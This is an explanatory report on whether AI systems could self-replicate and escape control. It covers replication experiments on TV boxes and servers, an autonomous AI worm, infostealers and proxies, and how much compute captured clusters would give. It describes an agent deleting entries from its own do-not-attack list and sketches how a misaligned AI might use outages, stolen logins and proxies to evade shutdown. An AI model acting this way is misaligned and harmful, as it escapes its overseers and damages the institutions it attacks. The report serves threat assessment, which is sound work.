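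For narrow jobs, a very small model may already be enough. In the same study, models with 3 billion weights or fewer were trained to identify relationships described in a text, such as who is whose sister. They could rival GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the larger models had no special training for the task and saw no worked examples.

Long tasks are harder. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 17 models on tool-use tasks at six levels of difficulty. Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights did about as well as GPT-5 at most levels but fell behind on the longest tasks. On one of these, both models failed all five attempts. Similarly, Anthropic found that small models could do many of the steps of replication but rarely the whole sequence.

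Some of these failures are easy to fix. On that same task, a model with 8 billion weights had been doing the work correctly but never submitting its decision. Adding a sentence that told it to submit raised its successes from zero to five in five attempts. The sentence made no difference to GPT-5 or Gemma, so better prompts can't be relied on to fix these failures. Still, the first result means that a model might become able to replicate without any improvement in its weights.

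A study published after Anthropic's report gives another reason to be careful with projections based on model size. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) examines small models with harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out computer tasks. It notes that a Qwen model with 4.7 billion weights, which fits on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, had outscored another developer's model with 35.5 billion on the same 18 tasks. The tasks did not include replication, but an unusually good model well below 30 billion weights could arrive sooner than the trend for its size suggests.

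### Objections to the report

Most critics accept Anthropic's measurements but object to its conclusions. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, pointed to the very slow TV boxes, the deliberately open connections and the separate server that ran the capable model. In a post that Townhall reproduced, he called the work interesting engineering but not yet evidence that AI worms could spread by themselves in the real world.

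Anthropic had conceded much of this. It described the easy hacking step as an "upper bound on real-world success" and said that its prediction of a future full of agents on all types of hardware went beyond its experiments. According to The Korea Times, it also said the experiments had not demonstrated replication through commercial data centers. But some of the real TV boxes in the Kimwolf botnet came from the factory with the same open connections, as Volny.centrum.cz points out. The test may therefore be a fair guide to the cheapest boxes but a poor one to devices with ordinary protection.

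Ciaran Martin, who accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration", also called the post an "interesting technical paper", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The fleet estimate supports his view that there is no immediate crisis, since two million hijacked boxes would provide less computing power than a small AI company can rent. The estimate does less to address Anthropic's warning about what small models may be able to do in a few months. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

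Anthropic stressed that an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. Bailey replied that Mirai had already infected many kinds of device, although people had to adapt the malware to each new type of chip. AI could take over that work and make botnets cheaper to build, but he did not think Anthropic had demonstrated this convincingly. Qwen set up inference on eight of nine hardware types, which is some evidence for Anthropic's claim, but an attacker would first have to break into the machines.

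He also distinguishes an AI botnet from worms that change their own code and behavior. To do the same, he says, the botnet would have to retrain its models, which Anthropic did not attempt. The closest thing to this was the notes that Qwen's copies left for each other. These could help later copies do a familiar job better, but they wouldn't turn a weak model into a strong one.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Freedom Bunker, a partisan American site, argues that a report about a Chinese open-weight model spreading itself helps build a case for restricting such models. Anthropic keeps its own weights private and would gain if its open-weight competitors faced new rules. The site adds that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Engadget also suggested the report might be marketing, because Anthropic filed to go public soon after it came out. Canal thought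 it more likely that AI companies are worried about each other's recklessness.

The report's recommendations don't fit the charge very well because, as Freedom Bunker itself notes, they contain no new rules for AI companies and deal mostly with internet providers and default passwords. Anthropic also had a practical reason to test open-weight models, since an AI can spread its weights only if it has them. Anthropic's critics have interests too. Shwartz Ziv works for Meta, which backed an industry letter urging policymakers not to rush into restrictions on open weights.

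Commercial interest could have affected the report's headline and choice of projection, the parts critics dispute most. It is a weaker reason to doubt the reported speed of the TV boxes, because that figure makes the threat look smaller and anyone can repeat the experiment with about $825 of hardware.

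## How far can an AI spread across office and server networks?

Anthropic has warned that small AI models may be able to replicate on household devices within months (KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*). In tests, a model with 27 billion weights has already replicated on servers with data-center GPUs.

In the first experiments of this kind, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked models to set up a copy in a place they had already been given access to, so the models did not have to hack into it. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50 percent of attempts and Qwen2.5 72B in 90 percent, according to the forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, which also points out some statistical gaps in the work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports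 that a later Fudan study reached 70 percent with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B.

### Breaking in first

In a study for Palisade Research, Air and colleagues put an AI agent on one machine and told it to break into a second, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. The instructions named the target, which had one planted weakness and GPUs powerful enough to run the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

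Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6 percent). Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81 percent). The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4.

| Model | Model it copied | Took control of target | Working copy on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
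| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% |

Palisade's researchers link the jump to progress in both hacking and coding, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The later Claude models improved on Opus 4 because they were much better at installing and running a large model on an unfamiliar machine. Better hacking can't explain their gains, because Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run. It transferred the weights in only 8 of those runs and got a working copy in 2. The later models may also have become better at hacking, but these targets were too easy to show it.

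The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another company's model on a hacked server, not whether it could steal its own weights from Anthropic, which it would have to do before it could spread as itself. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the smaller one needed only a single A100, an Nvidia data-center chip older than the H100.

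These percentages all exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 15 percent. Refusals might hinder a criminal using the model, but they are little protection against an AI that has its own reasons to spread.

Palisade told the models to replicate, so its results don't show whether an AI would have such reasons. Air and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, although models' success at replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting on its own.

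### Four countries and 13,000 copies

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy then reached a fourth machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. The agent had to find a different weakness in each machine, but it did not have to find the machines themselves, because the researchers had set up each one to point to the next.

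The borders did not hinder the agent, but they would make it much harder to shut down, because doing so would require cooperation from companies and perhaps authorities in four countries.

The chain shows that this can happen, but Palisade's repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B are a better guide to how often. Again leaving out refusals, the model succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first target, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third. Each stage began from a successful copy, so an agent with one try at each stage would complete all three about once in a thousand times. A real agent could keep trying as long as nobody noticed the failures.

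The Decoder also describes a public simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade built it using the success rates and times from its tests. The simulator lets copies make more copies and gives them unlimited targets. Palisade calls the result an upper limit, since real agents would have to find vulnerable machines with good GPUs and would often meet better defenses.

A simple calculation gives a similar number. If an attempt takes 45 minutes and 81 percent of attempts succeed, each round multiplies the number of copies by 1.81. Sixteen rounds take twelve hours and produce about 13,000 copies. But this assumes every copy is as good at replicating as Opus 4.6, and in the tests Opus made copies of Qwen3.5-122B. At that model's 19 percent success rate, sixteen rounds would produce about 16 copies, and at Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent, about 96.

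Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 H100s, all on poorly defended servers that the AI could reach from the internet. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

### A worm that shares its GPUs

Unlike the targets in Palisade's tests, most office computers can't run the model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that could use such computers anyway. The researchers, several of them at the University of Toronto, made a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, and designated five of them as GPU machines. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

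When the worm takes over a GPU machine, it tries to install the model there. On other machines, it installs only the agent software, which sends requests to a GPU machine and carries out the instructions the model returns. This lets a printer or camera help attack other devices on the network even though it can't run the model. If one GPU machine goes offline or is overloaded, the software can send requests to another.

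Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, and nobody helped it once it had started. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The paper reports the 23.1 machines as 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70 percent.

Only 44 percent of attempts gained control of the target. The others usually failed because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. But when one copy gave up on a machine, another could try it later with a different approach. This worked well in a network where nobody was reacting to the failed attempts.

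The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half of the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. In 2017 a conventional worm, WannaCry, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days. But WannaCry relied on weaknesses its programmers had chosen in advance, so fixing those was enough to keep it out. The Toronto worm looked for whatever weakness a machine had. The researchers also gave it access to published information about weaknesses that had become public only after the model's training ended, which let it gain control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines that had them.

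The agent sometimes changed its own software as well. Guan and colleagues had included a list of machines it must not attack, and on several occasions the agent removed from the list the address of a machine it was about to target. Controls outside the virtual machines kept it contained. A worm's creator who hoped to limit its spread with such a list would not have those outside controls.

### When GPUs are scarce

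The 15 runs are little guide to how the worm would cope with a shortage of GPUs. The runs took place at the same time and shared 30 GPUs, which the researchers put in a pool outside the simulated networks. Every copy of the worm used this pool, so the worm's computing power didn't depend on how many of the five GPU machines it took over.

Each run could send the model about ten requests at a time, on average, throughout. An A100 could handle about three, so a worm that had captured only one A100 would have had less than a third of the capacity that the runs had, and as many as 20 copies might have had to share it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their spreading times may be optimistic for this reason.

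In the 15 runs, switching off one machine would have cut off every copy of the worm from the model, because each copy sent its requests back through earlier copies to the machine where the worm had started. Guan and colleagues nonetheless write that the worm has no single point of failure, since the remaining copies can carry on if people disable some of the infected machines. A worm with models on several captured GPU machines would not depend on a single machine in this way, but the runs did not test one.

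In a separate experiment, the researchers attached real GPUs to the five GPU machines and gave the worm administrator access to them. It got the model and a new copy of itself working in 22 of 32 attempts. When it didn't have to install the model, it started a copy in 30 of 32. At the first rate, a worm that took over all five machines and tried once on each would end up with three or four working models. On A100s, these could handle about ten requests at once, the same as each run's share of the pool. The pool therefore provided a roughly realistic amount of computing power for the late stages of an infection but too much for the early ones, unless the worm arrived with GPUs captured elsewhere.

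Five GPU machines out of 33 is probably a high proportion for an ordinary office. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs in four years, most with enough memory for their model. They divided Nvidia's data-center revenue by typical prices, which probably overestimates the number because the revenue includes networking equipment. But a few large technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a worm might go through many offices without finding a suitable GPU.

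### Would anyone notice the weights?

The main objection to these scenarios is that model weights are very large. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, as saying that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every hacked machine would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain".

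Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, while most malware is a tiny fraction of that size. Sending it would use the full capacity of a one-gigabit-per-second connection for 16 minutes, or of a 100-megabit-per-second connection for more than two and a half hours.

But smaller models may be good enough. Qwen3.5-122B's file takes up about one byte per weight. At that rate, a model with 27 billion weights would take up about 27 gigabytes, which the faster connection could carry in less than four minutes. Compressing it to half a byte per weight would halve that time. In Palisade's tests, the 27-billion-weight model was also better at copying itself than the larger model, so an AI that used a smaller model to avoid detection would not necessarily be less likely to succeed.

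The AI could also avoid sending the weights from one victim to the next. In some of Palisade's runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested this. On the victim's network, this looks like an employee downloading a popular model. It works only for publicly available models. An AI whose goals had changed during further training would still need to send the changed weights, because the public file contains only the original model.

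Only the machines that run the model need its weights, because the others just exchange text with it. If the Toronto worm installed its model on all five GPU machines, it would move at most 400 gigabytes, compared with more than 2,600 if all 33 machines needed a copy. A printer that constantly sends text to a GPU server is also suspicious, but it is much harder to spot than a 100-gigabyte transfer.

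Air and colleagues add that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. A file of 119 gigabytes would stand out at an accounting firm, but a machine-learning laboratory, which is far more likely to have the GPUs, might move several in a day. They also point out that replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That comparison is less convincing, because many intruders try hard to stay hidden and a worm that moves huge files might be found much sooner.

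O'Reilly's other objection, that the test environments were like "soft jelly", is harder to answer. He expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues agree that their targets lacked the defenses of real systems. In the Toronto network, every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software. According to TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, expects security tools, old systems and inconsistent settings to make real networks harder to attack.

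Guan and colleagues chose weaknesses from catalogs of those that attackers really use, so the worm could plausibly get into some machines in many companies. But the experiments don't show how far it would get before someone stopped it, because nobody tried to stop it in either one.

### Between endpoints and clusters

The most useful machines in both experiments had one or two good GPUs. Such machines are a small minority of the world's computers, and they are neither ordinary endpoints nor large clusters. A university department, an engineering company or a small cloud provider might have a few.

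Machines on office and server networks are much better targets than TV boxes for an AI that needs computing power, because each one is far faster and can hold a whole model by itself.

Captured machines would still not give an AI anything like the resources of a large AI company. Even 100,000 captured H100s would be a tiny fraction of what Google owns. The AI would also be running models small enough for one or two GPUs, and in these tests such models often failed at tasks that Opus 4.6 could do. It could be a very troublesome worm, but it would be poorly placed to out-research the rest of the world.

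Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, though they tested it only on data-center chips. If it works as well on a gaming PC, some household computers would also be among the minority of machines useful to a misaligned AI.

Machines without GPUs were still important to the worm's spread in the Toronto experiment. They made up 28 of the 33 machines, and the worm often needed a password from one machine to get into another. An AI may have to go through many ordinary computers to reach a company's few good GPUs.

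## What do ordinary machines offer besides computing power?

The strongest case for endpoints is that they could give a misaligned AI the kind of help that the Toronto worm got from machines without GPUs. Most household devices are poor at running AI models, but an AI running on better hardware elsewhere would still have to act on the world. Banks, hospitals and ministries run on ordinary computers, and their employees log in from ordinary laptops. An AI that controls enough of these machines can stop an institution from working or act in its employees' names, and it can use household devices to hide where its orders come from.

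### Disruption

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many devices send traffic to one target until it can no longer answer genuine requests. Weak devices are suited to this because sending junk traffic takes only an internet connection and very little processing. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai, a botnet of such devices, had 600,000 infections at its peak.

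Engadget reports that the criminals behind the attack of 21 October 2016 were aiming at Sony's PlayStation Network and hit Dyn in the process. Without Dyn, many browsers couldn't find Amazon's servers, even if those servers were working. At the height of the attack, Dyn failed to answer about 75 percent of the measuring points run worldwide by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet performance.

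Ordinary users' computers made the attack on Dyn worse, because computers resend requests that go unanswered. The repeated requests also confused Dyn about the size of the attack. Dyn first reported tens of millions of addresses, in a statement that Channel Futures' *Dyn* reproduced, but its later analysis put the number of malicious devices at up to 100,000, according to NH Business Review's *Dyn issues analysis of ‘complex and sophisticated’ cyberattacks*. A botnet of 100,000 devices would be about a sixth of Mirai's peak size.

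The attacks came in waves over 18 hours, but Dyn had largely recovered from the second wave by about 1 p.m., partly by extending the defenses it had set up during the first. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue. A fraction of a botnet of cheap devices cut off some of the world's largest companies for part of a day because they all relied on Dyn.

An accident in July 2024 affected far more valuable machines. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches company computers for intruders, and CrowdStrike updates it over the internet. On 19 July it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the effects were large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Parametrix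 estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost about $5.4 billion, according to The Star's *CrowdStrike’s CEO says 97% of sensors hit by outage back online* (2024).

An update from one company crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone having to break into them. An AI that controlled such an update channel could crash computers on purpose. Criminals have already used a similar channel on cheaper devices. Google and other experts concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had shipped more than 1.3 million TV boxes with malware, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Google says that Videostrong then sold criminals access to the boxes and loaded the criminals' malware onto them.

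Most of CrowdStrike's customers recovered within days, although somebody had to repair each crashed computer by hand. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet-facing services of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruptions at 759. In their recovery data, 58 percent of hospital services were back within 6 hours, and 8 percent were down for more than 48. The scans could detect only services that answer requests from the internet, so a computer on a ward might have been out of use for longer. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that 45,000 of the hospital group's computers crashed and that staff had to keep records on paper.

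By 25 July, six days after the update, more than 97 percent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online. Delta, the hardest-hit airline, said its operations returned to normal the same day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) puts the share of computers online at about 99 percent on 29 July and notes that it normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

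Recovery from a deliberate attack would probably take longer than it did in July 2024, when the cause was known and nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs. An attacker can delete data, or crash the computers again once people have fixed them. When a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to work without its usual systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

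### Access

An infostealer is malware that copies the passwords and other login data stored on a computer and sends them to a criminal. Flashpoint (2026), a company that tracks online crime, counted more than 11.1 million machines infected with infostealers in 2025 and 3.3 billion passwords and other credentials stolen from them. The mid-year edition of Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reports another 7.4 million machines and 1.7 billion credentials in the first half of 2026.

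Other companies' figures differ a lot. Flashpoint's figures imply about 300 credentials per machine in 2025, whereas Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* gives an average of 87. SpyCloud counted 642.4 million credentials from 13.2 million infections, according to a press release published by TechRound, or about 49 per infection. These companies probably count different things, and all of them sell protection against the thefts. Even by the lowest figure, an infected computer exposes dozens of accounts on average.

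The stolen data includes session cookies, which are more useful than passwords. A session cookie is a small file that a website gives the browser when someone logs in. The browser sends it with each later request so that the person doesn't have to log in again. A thief who copies the cookie can often use the account without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone, because the website treats the thief as a customer or employee who is already logged in.

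The damage an intruder can do from a compromised computer depends on whose computer it is. Administrators at a hospital group with 45,000 computers can't visit each one to install a program, so they use a system that sends instructions to all of them. An intruder with an administrator's logged-in session might be able to install software on every computer, create new accounts and turn off the security tools. For an AI that wanted to control the hospital, the administrator's laptop would be more useful than a million compromised TV boxes, which could generate a lot of internet traffic but couldn't send instructions to the hospital's computers.

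A company can make the laptop less valuable by requiring a second person to approve major changes and, as Flashpoint recommends, by making sessions expire quickly so that a stolen cookie soon stops working. The intruder also has to find the right laptop. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure*, based on data from 18.7 million infections, found that the share exposing a company login rose from about 6 percent in January 2024 to nearly 14 percent in November 2025. If 14 percent of the machines in Flashpoint's latest count exposed one, the total would be about a million machines in six months, but only a small proportion would belong to administrators.

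AI could help with the search. According to Flashpoint, criminals are connecting AI agents to stolen data, and the agents pick out valuable accounts and try stolen sessions on thousands of services at once. Criminals also sell the data, so an AI with money could buy logins, including logins to cloud accounts that come with computing power, without infecting any machines.

### Cover

Every request on the internet comes from a numerical address, which usually reveals roughly where the sender is and whether the connection belongs to a household or a data center. A bank might block a login from a data center in another country even if the password is correct, while the same login from a home in the customer's city would look much less suspicious. Residential proxy services make their customers' traffic appear to come from homes by routing it through devices there, often without the owners' knowledge.

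The Kimwolf botnet used its devices to relay advertising fraud, attempts to take over accounts and the mass copying of websites. About two-thirds of the devices were TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Kimwolf's operators also made money by installing apps on the devices and selling denial-of-service attacks. American prosecutors say that the botnet issued more than 25,000 attack commands and that its attacks reached nearly 30 terabits per second, a record, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026). A TV box can do all of this work, even if it runs AI models very slowly.

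Stolen logins are more useful to attackers who can hide their location. Criminals used SocksEscort, a proxy service built on hacked routers, to hide their locations while they took over bank and cryptocurrency accounts. One victim in New York lost about $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud* (2026).

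Governments' hackers use these services too. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, using addresses from a proxy network called IPIDEA. A misaligned AI could hide among these users, because investigators who traced an attack to a digital photo frame in Brazil would not know whether a criminal, a spy or an AI was behind it.

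However, a proxy hides the sender only from the target and from people investigating at the target's end. The company that runs the AI's data center can still see traffic leaving the building, and constant traffic to household addresses might look odd. Proxies are therefore more useful to an AI that has already escaped than to one whose developer is watching its connections.

An AI wouldn't need its own botnet for this either, because it could rent connections from a service such as IPIDEA, which advertised more than 100 million household connections in a single week. Renting would make the AI dependent on a business that the authorities can close. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service that used at least two million hijacked devices.

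### Would this give an AI lasting control?

Disrupting computers wouldn't by itself give an AI control over people. Crashing a hospital's computers stops the staff from using them, but it doesn't make the staff do what the attacker wants. An AI could threaten to repeat the attack unless they complied, and the threat would be more credible if the damage from the first attack had taken weeks to repair. But if the AI brought down too much of the internet, it would lose contact with its own copies and with the machines it had hijacked.

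A short disruption could still help a misaligned AI at the right moment. Suppose an AI in a data center needed three more days to finish copying itself elsewhere. For those three days, an outage like CrowdStrike's might occupy the people who would otherwise stop the AI. The outage would help less if those people already knew about the AI, since they could phone the data center and have someone cut the power.

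An intruder with an administrator's session comes closer to control, because they can use an institution's computers instead of just breaking them. This access lasts only if the intruder can make new accounts faster than people find and close them. An AI could also turn temporary access into something that lasts longer, such as money in an account that nobody connects with the theft. Controlling an office's computers gives an AI a lot of influence over the people who work there, as long as they don't realize who is giving the orders. But employees can refuse strange instructions or go back to paper, as the staff at Mass General Brigham did.

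The AI also needs enough computing power and skill to use what it has stolen. In Anthropic's estimate, two million TV boxes produce 52,000 tokens per second, or about 4.5 billion a day. If an AI used 100,000 tokens on each stolen company login, the boxes could work through 45,000 logins a day and a million in a little over three weeks. A large botnet could therefore make some use of a great many logins. But getting from an employee's mailbox to control of a company without alarming anyone is a long task, and models small enough for TV boxes tend to fail at long tasks. A much better model in a data center would get far more out of the same logins.

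This makes endpoints valuable mainly to an AI that already has good hardware elsewhere. Instead of hijacking them, such an AI can also buy logins and rent household connections, or its operators may give it accounts for its work. The argument is strongest for an AI that has none of these alternatives, because a few well-chosen laptops could give it access to everything else, including the data centers.

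### Why the number of infected machines says little

Even basic counts of the devices in a botnet are often wrong. Researchers usually count internet addresses, but internet providers move addresses between customers, so one device can appear under several. The Chinese security firm XLab saw 2.7 million addresses connected with Kimwolf but estimated that the botnet had 1.8 million or more devices. These are never all online at once, because people switch their TV boxes off at night. The gap was much larger for SocksEscort, a service that had offered about 369,000 addresses since 2020 but listed only about 8,000 infected routers in February 2026.

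Flashpoint's total of 7.4 million infostealer infections in six months doesn't mean that criminals control 7.4 million computers today, because an infostealer can take everything useful in a single run. If the owner then removes the malware but doesn't change the passwords, the computer is no longer counted as infected, but the thief can still use the accounts.

Even a correct count would give very different machines equal weight. Tully and colleagues examined 1,098 disrupted services and could link 239 directly to patient care, such as systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half were either unrelated to patient care, such as donation pages and alumni websites, or impossible to identify.

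An ordinary machine can also be valuable because of the network it is on. Krebs on Security (2026) later reported that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and corporate networks, and it can search the local network for other devices to infect. A cheap TV box in a ministry's meeting room could therefore be more useful to an intruder than thousands of identical boxes in living rooms. The most valuable machines may be those from which other computers accept software. Taking over a security company's update server would add only one machine to a count of infected machines, but it could let an AI send its own software to the computers of the company's customers.

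## What would control of a few GPU clusters add?

With more computing power, an AI could make better use of stolen access. If it controlled a few GPU clusters, it could run the most capable models, run huge numbers of copies at high speed, and train a successor stronger than itself. Household devices do all of this badly. But running one very good model would take far less data-center hardware than training a better one.

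### Running the best models

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.2 needs at least 19 of them, or five if someone compresses it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their best models, but about 190 H100s could hold a model ten times as large as GLM-5.2. Even a model that large wouldn't need a whole cluster, and a small cloud company might own enough chips.

More chips let an AI think faster and do more at once. Splitting a model across more chips gives each chip fewer weights to read per token, so the model produces tokens faster, until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. In the estimates below, a "copy" means one agent at work, and many copies may share the same weights.

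### How many copies could a cluster run?

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies depends on his rough estimates of the computation needed to train a human-level AI and to run one copy. He put the latter at 10^14 operations per second. He adapted both estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates AI's hardware needs by comparison with the human brain. His estimate for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central one, which allows more copies to run on the same hardware. However, he notes on Cold Takes that her central estimates would strengthen his argument, though they would also put human-level AI further in the future.

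The AIs in this argument are no smarter than people. Their advantage is that they outnumber Google's employees by more than 1,000 to one and members of the American armed forces, including reservists, by more than 100 to one. Karnofsky treated this as a starting population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and they could research how to run more copies on the same chips. He thought their number could quickly reach billions.

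To run 300 million copies at once, an AI would need hardware performing about 3 × 10^22 operations per second, or roughly 16 million H100-equivalents working at full speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Karnofsky's AI would therefore have needed all the AI hardware then running in the world. This doesn't refute his example, which was set around 2036, but an AI that captured one of today's clusters could run far fewer copies.

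One example is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's company xAI. By August 2026 it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. It could host 22 million copies at Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, or 5.5 million at Steinhardt's upper estimate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

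Both numbers are probably too high for real models, because they are calculated as if the chips always work at full speed. H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, as Epoch AI notes, and memory speed often limits inference.

OpenAI's business offers a rough check. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its computing power about equally between research and inference that year. The inference half served around a billion users, or about 1,150 per H100-equivalent. If the average user kept a model busy for one minute a day, each H100-equivalent would do about 19 hours of work a day, a little less than one copy running around the clock. At that rate, Colossus 2 could run about 900,000 copies. At five minutes per user, it could run more than four million. The minutes are guesses,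 and the chips could do somewhat more than this because OpenAI needs spare capacity for busy periods.

Even 900,000 copies would do the work of more than four million people, because each would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for a full-time employee. That is about twice as many people as Walmart employs, but far fewer than the 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population that Karnofsky imagined. This estimate assumes that one copy can do a person's job. Copies of the same model tend to share its weaknesses, so adding more may not help with a task that the model can't do.

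### Training a stronger successor

Training is harder to spread out than inference. In the usual method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different pieces of text. Each group calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average their results, update their copies and begin the next step with identical models.

Training a model the size of GLM-5.2 would require each group to share about 1,490 gigabytes of data at every step, at two bytes per weight. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take about a week to send this once, and a large training run has many thousands of steps. H100 clusters commonly have a 400-gigabit-per-second link for each chip, which is 20,000 times as fast.

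Researchers have found ways to send less data. Each location can train its own copy of the model for a hundred or more steps, then share only the total change. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The experiment showed that ordinary internet links don't prevent training. But these were data-center chips, and far fewer than the largest developers use.

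Slow links matter less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts are inference, so scattered machines can make them and send back the results. Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way in 2025. An AI with a botnet of gaming PCs might be able to do the same with a small model, but each PC would need enough memory to hold the model and would have to keep downloading new weights.

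Developing a successor also takes a lot of research before the main training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other companies. Many experiments can run independently, so an AI could spread them over several smaller clusters. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

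Lacking a large cluster would limit an AI most in the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if recent trends continue, the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. That is more than twice the size of Colossus 2. But an AI wouldn't need to match the largest run to train a better successor, particularly if it had found a more efficient method through its experiments.

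### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that five companies own most of the world's AI chips. It counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so its figures are a poor guide to which AI systems run on the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but use many of them to recommend videos and advertisements, and Google also rents chips to other companies.

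If an AI gained control of its developer's systems, the computing power available to it would depend on how much the developer uses. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of that usage for December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
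| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

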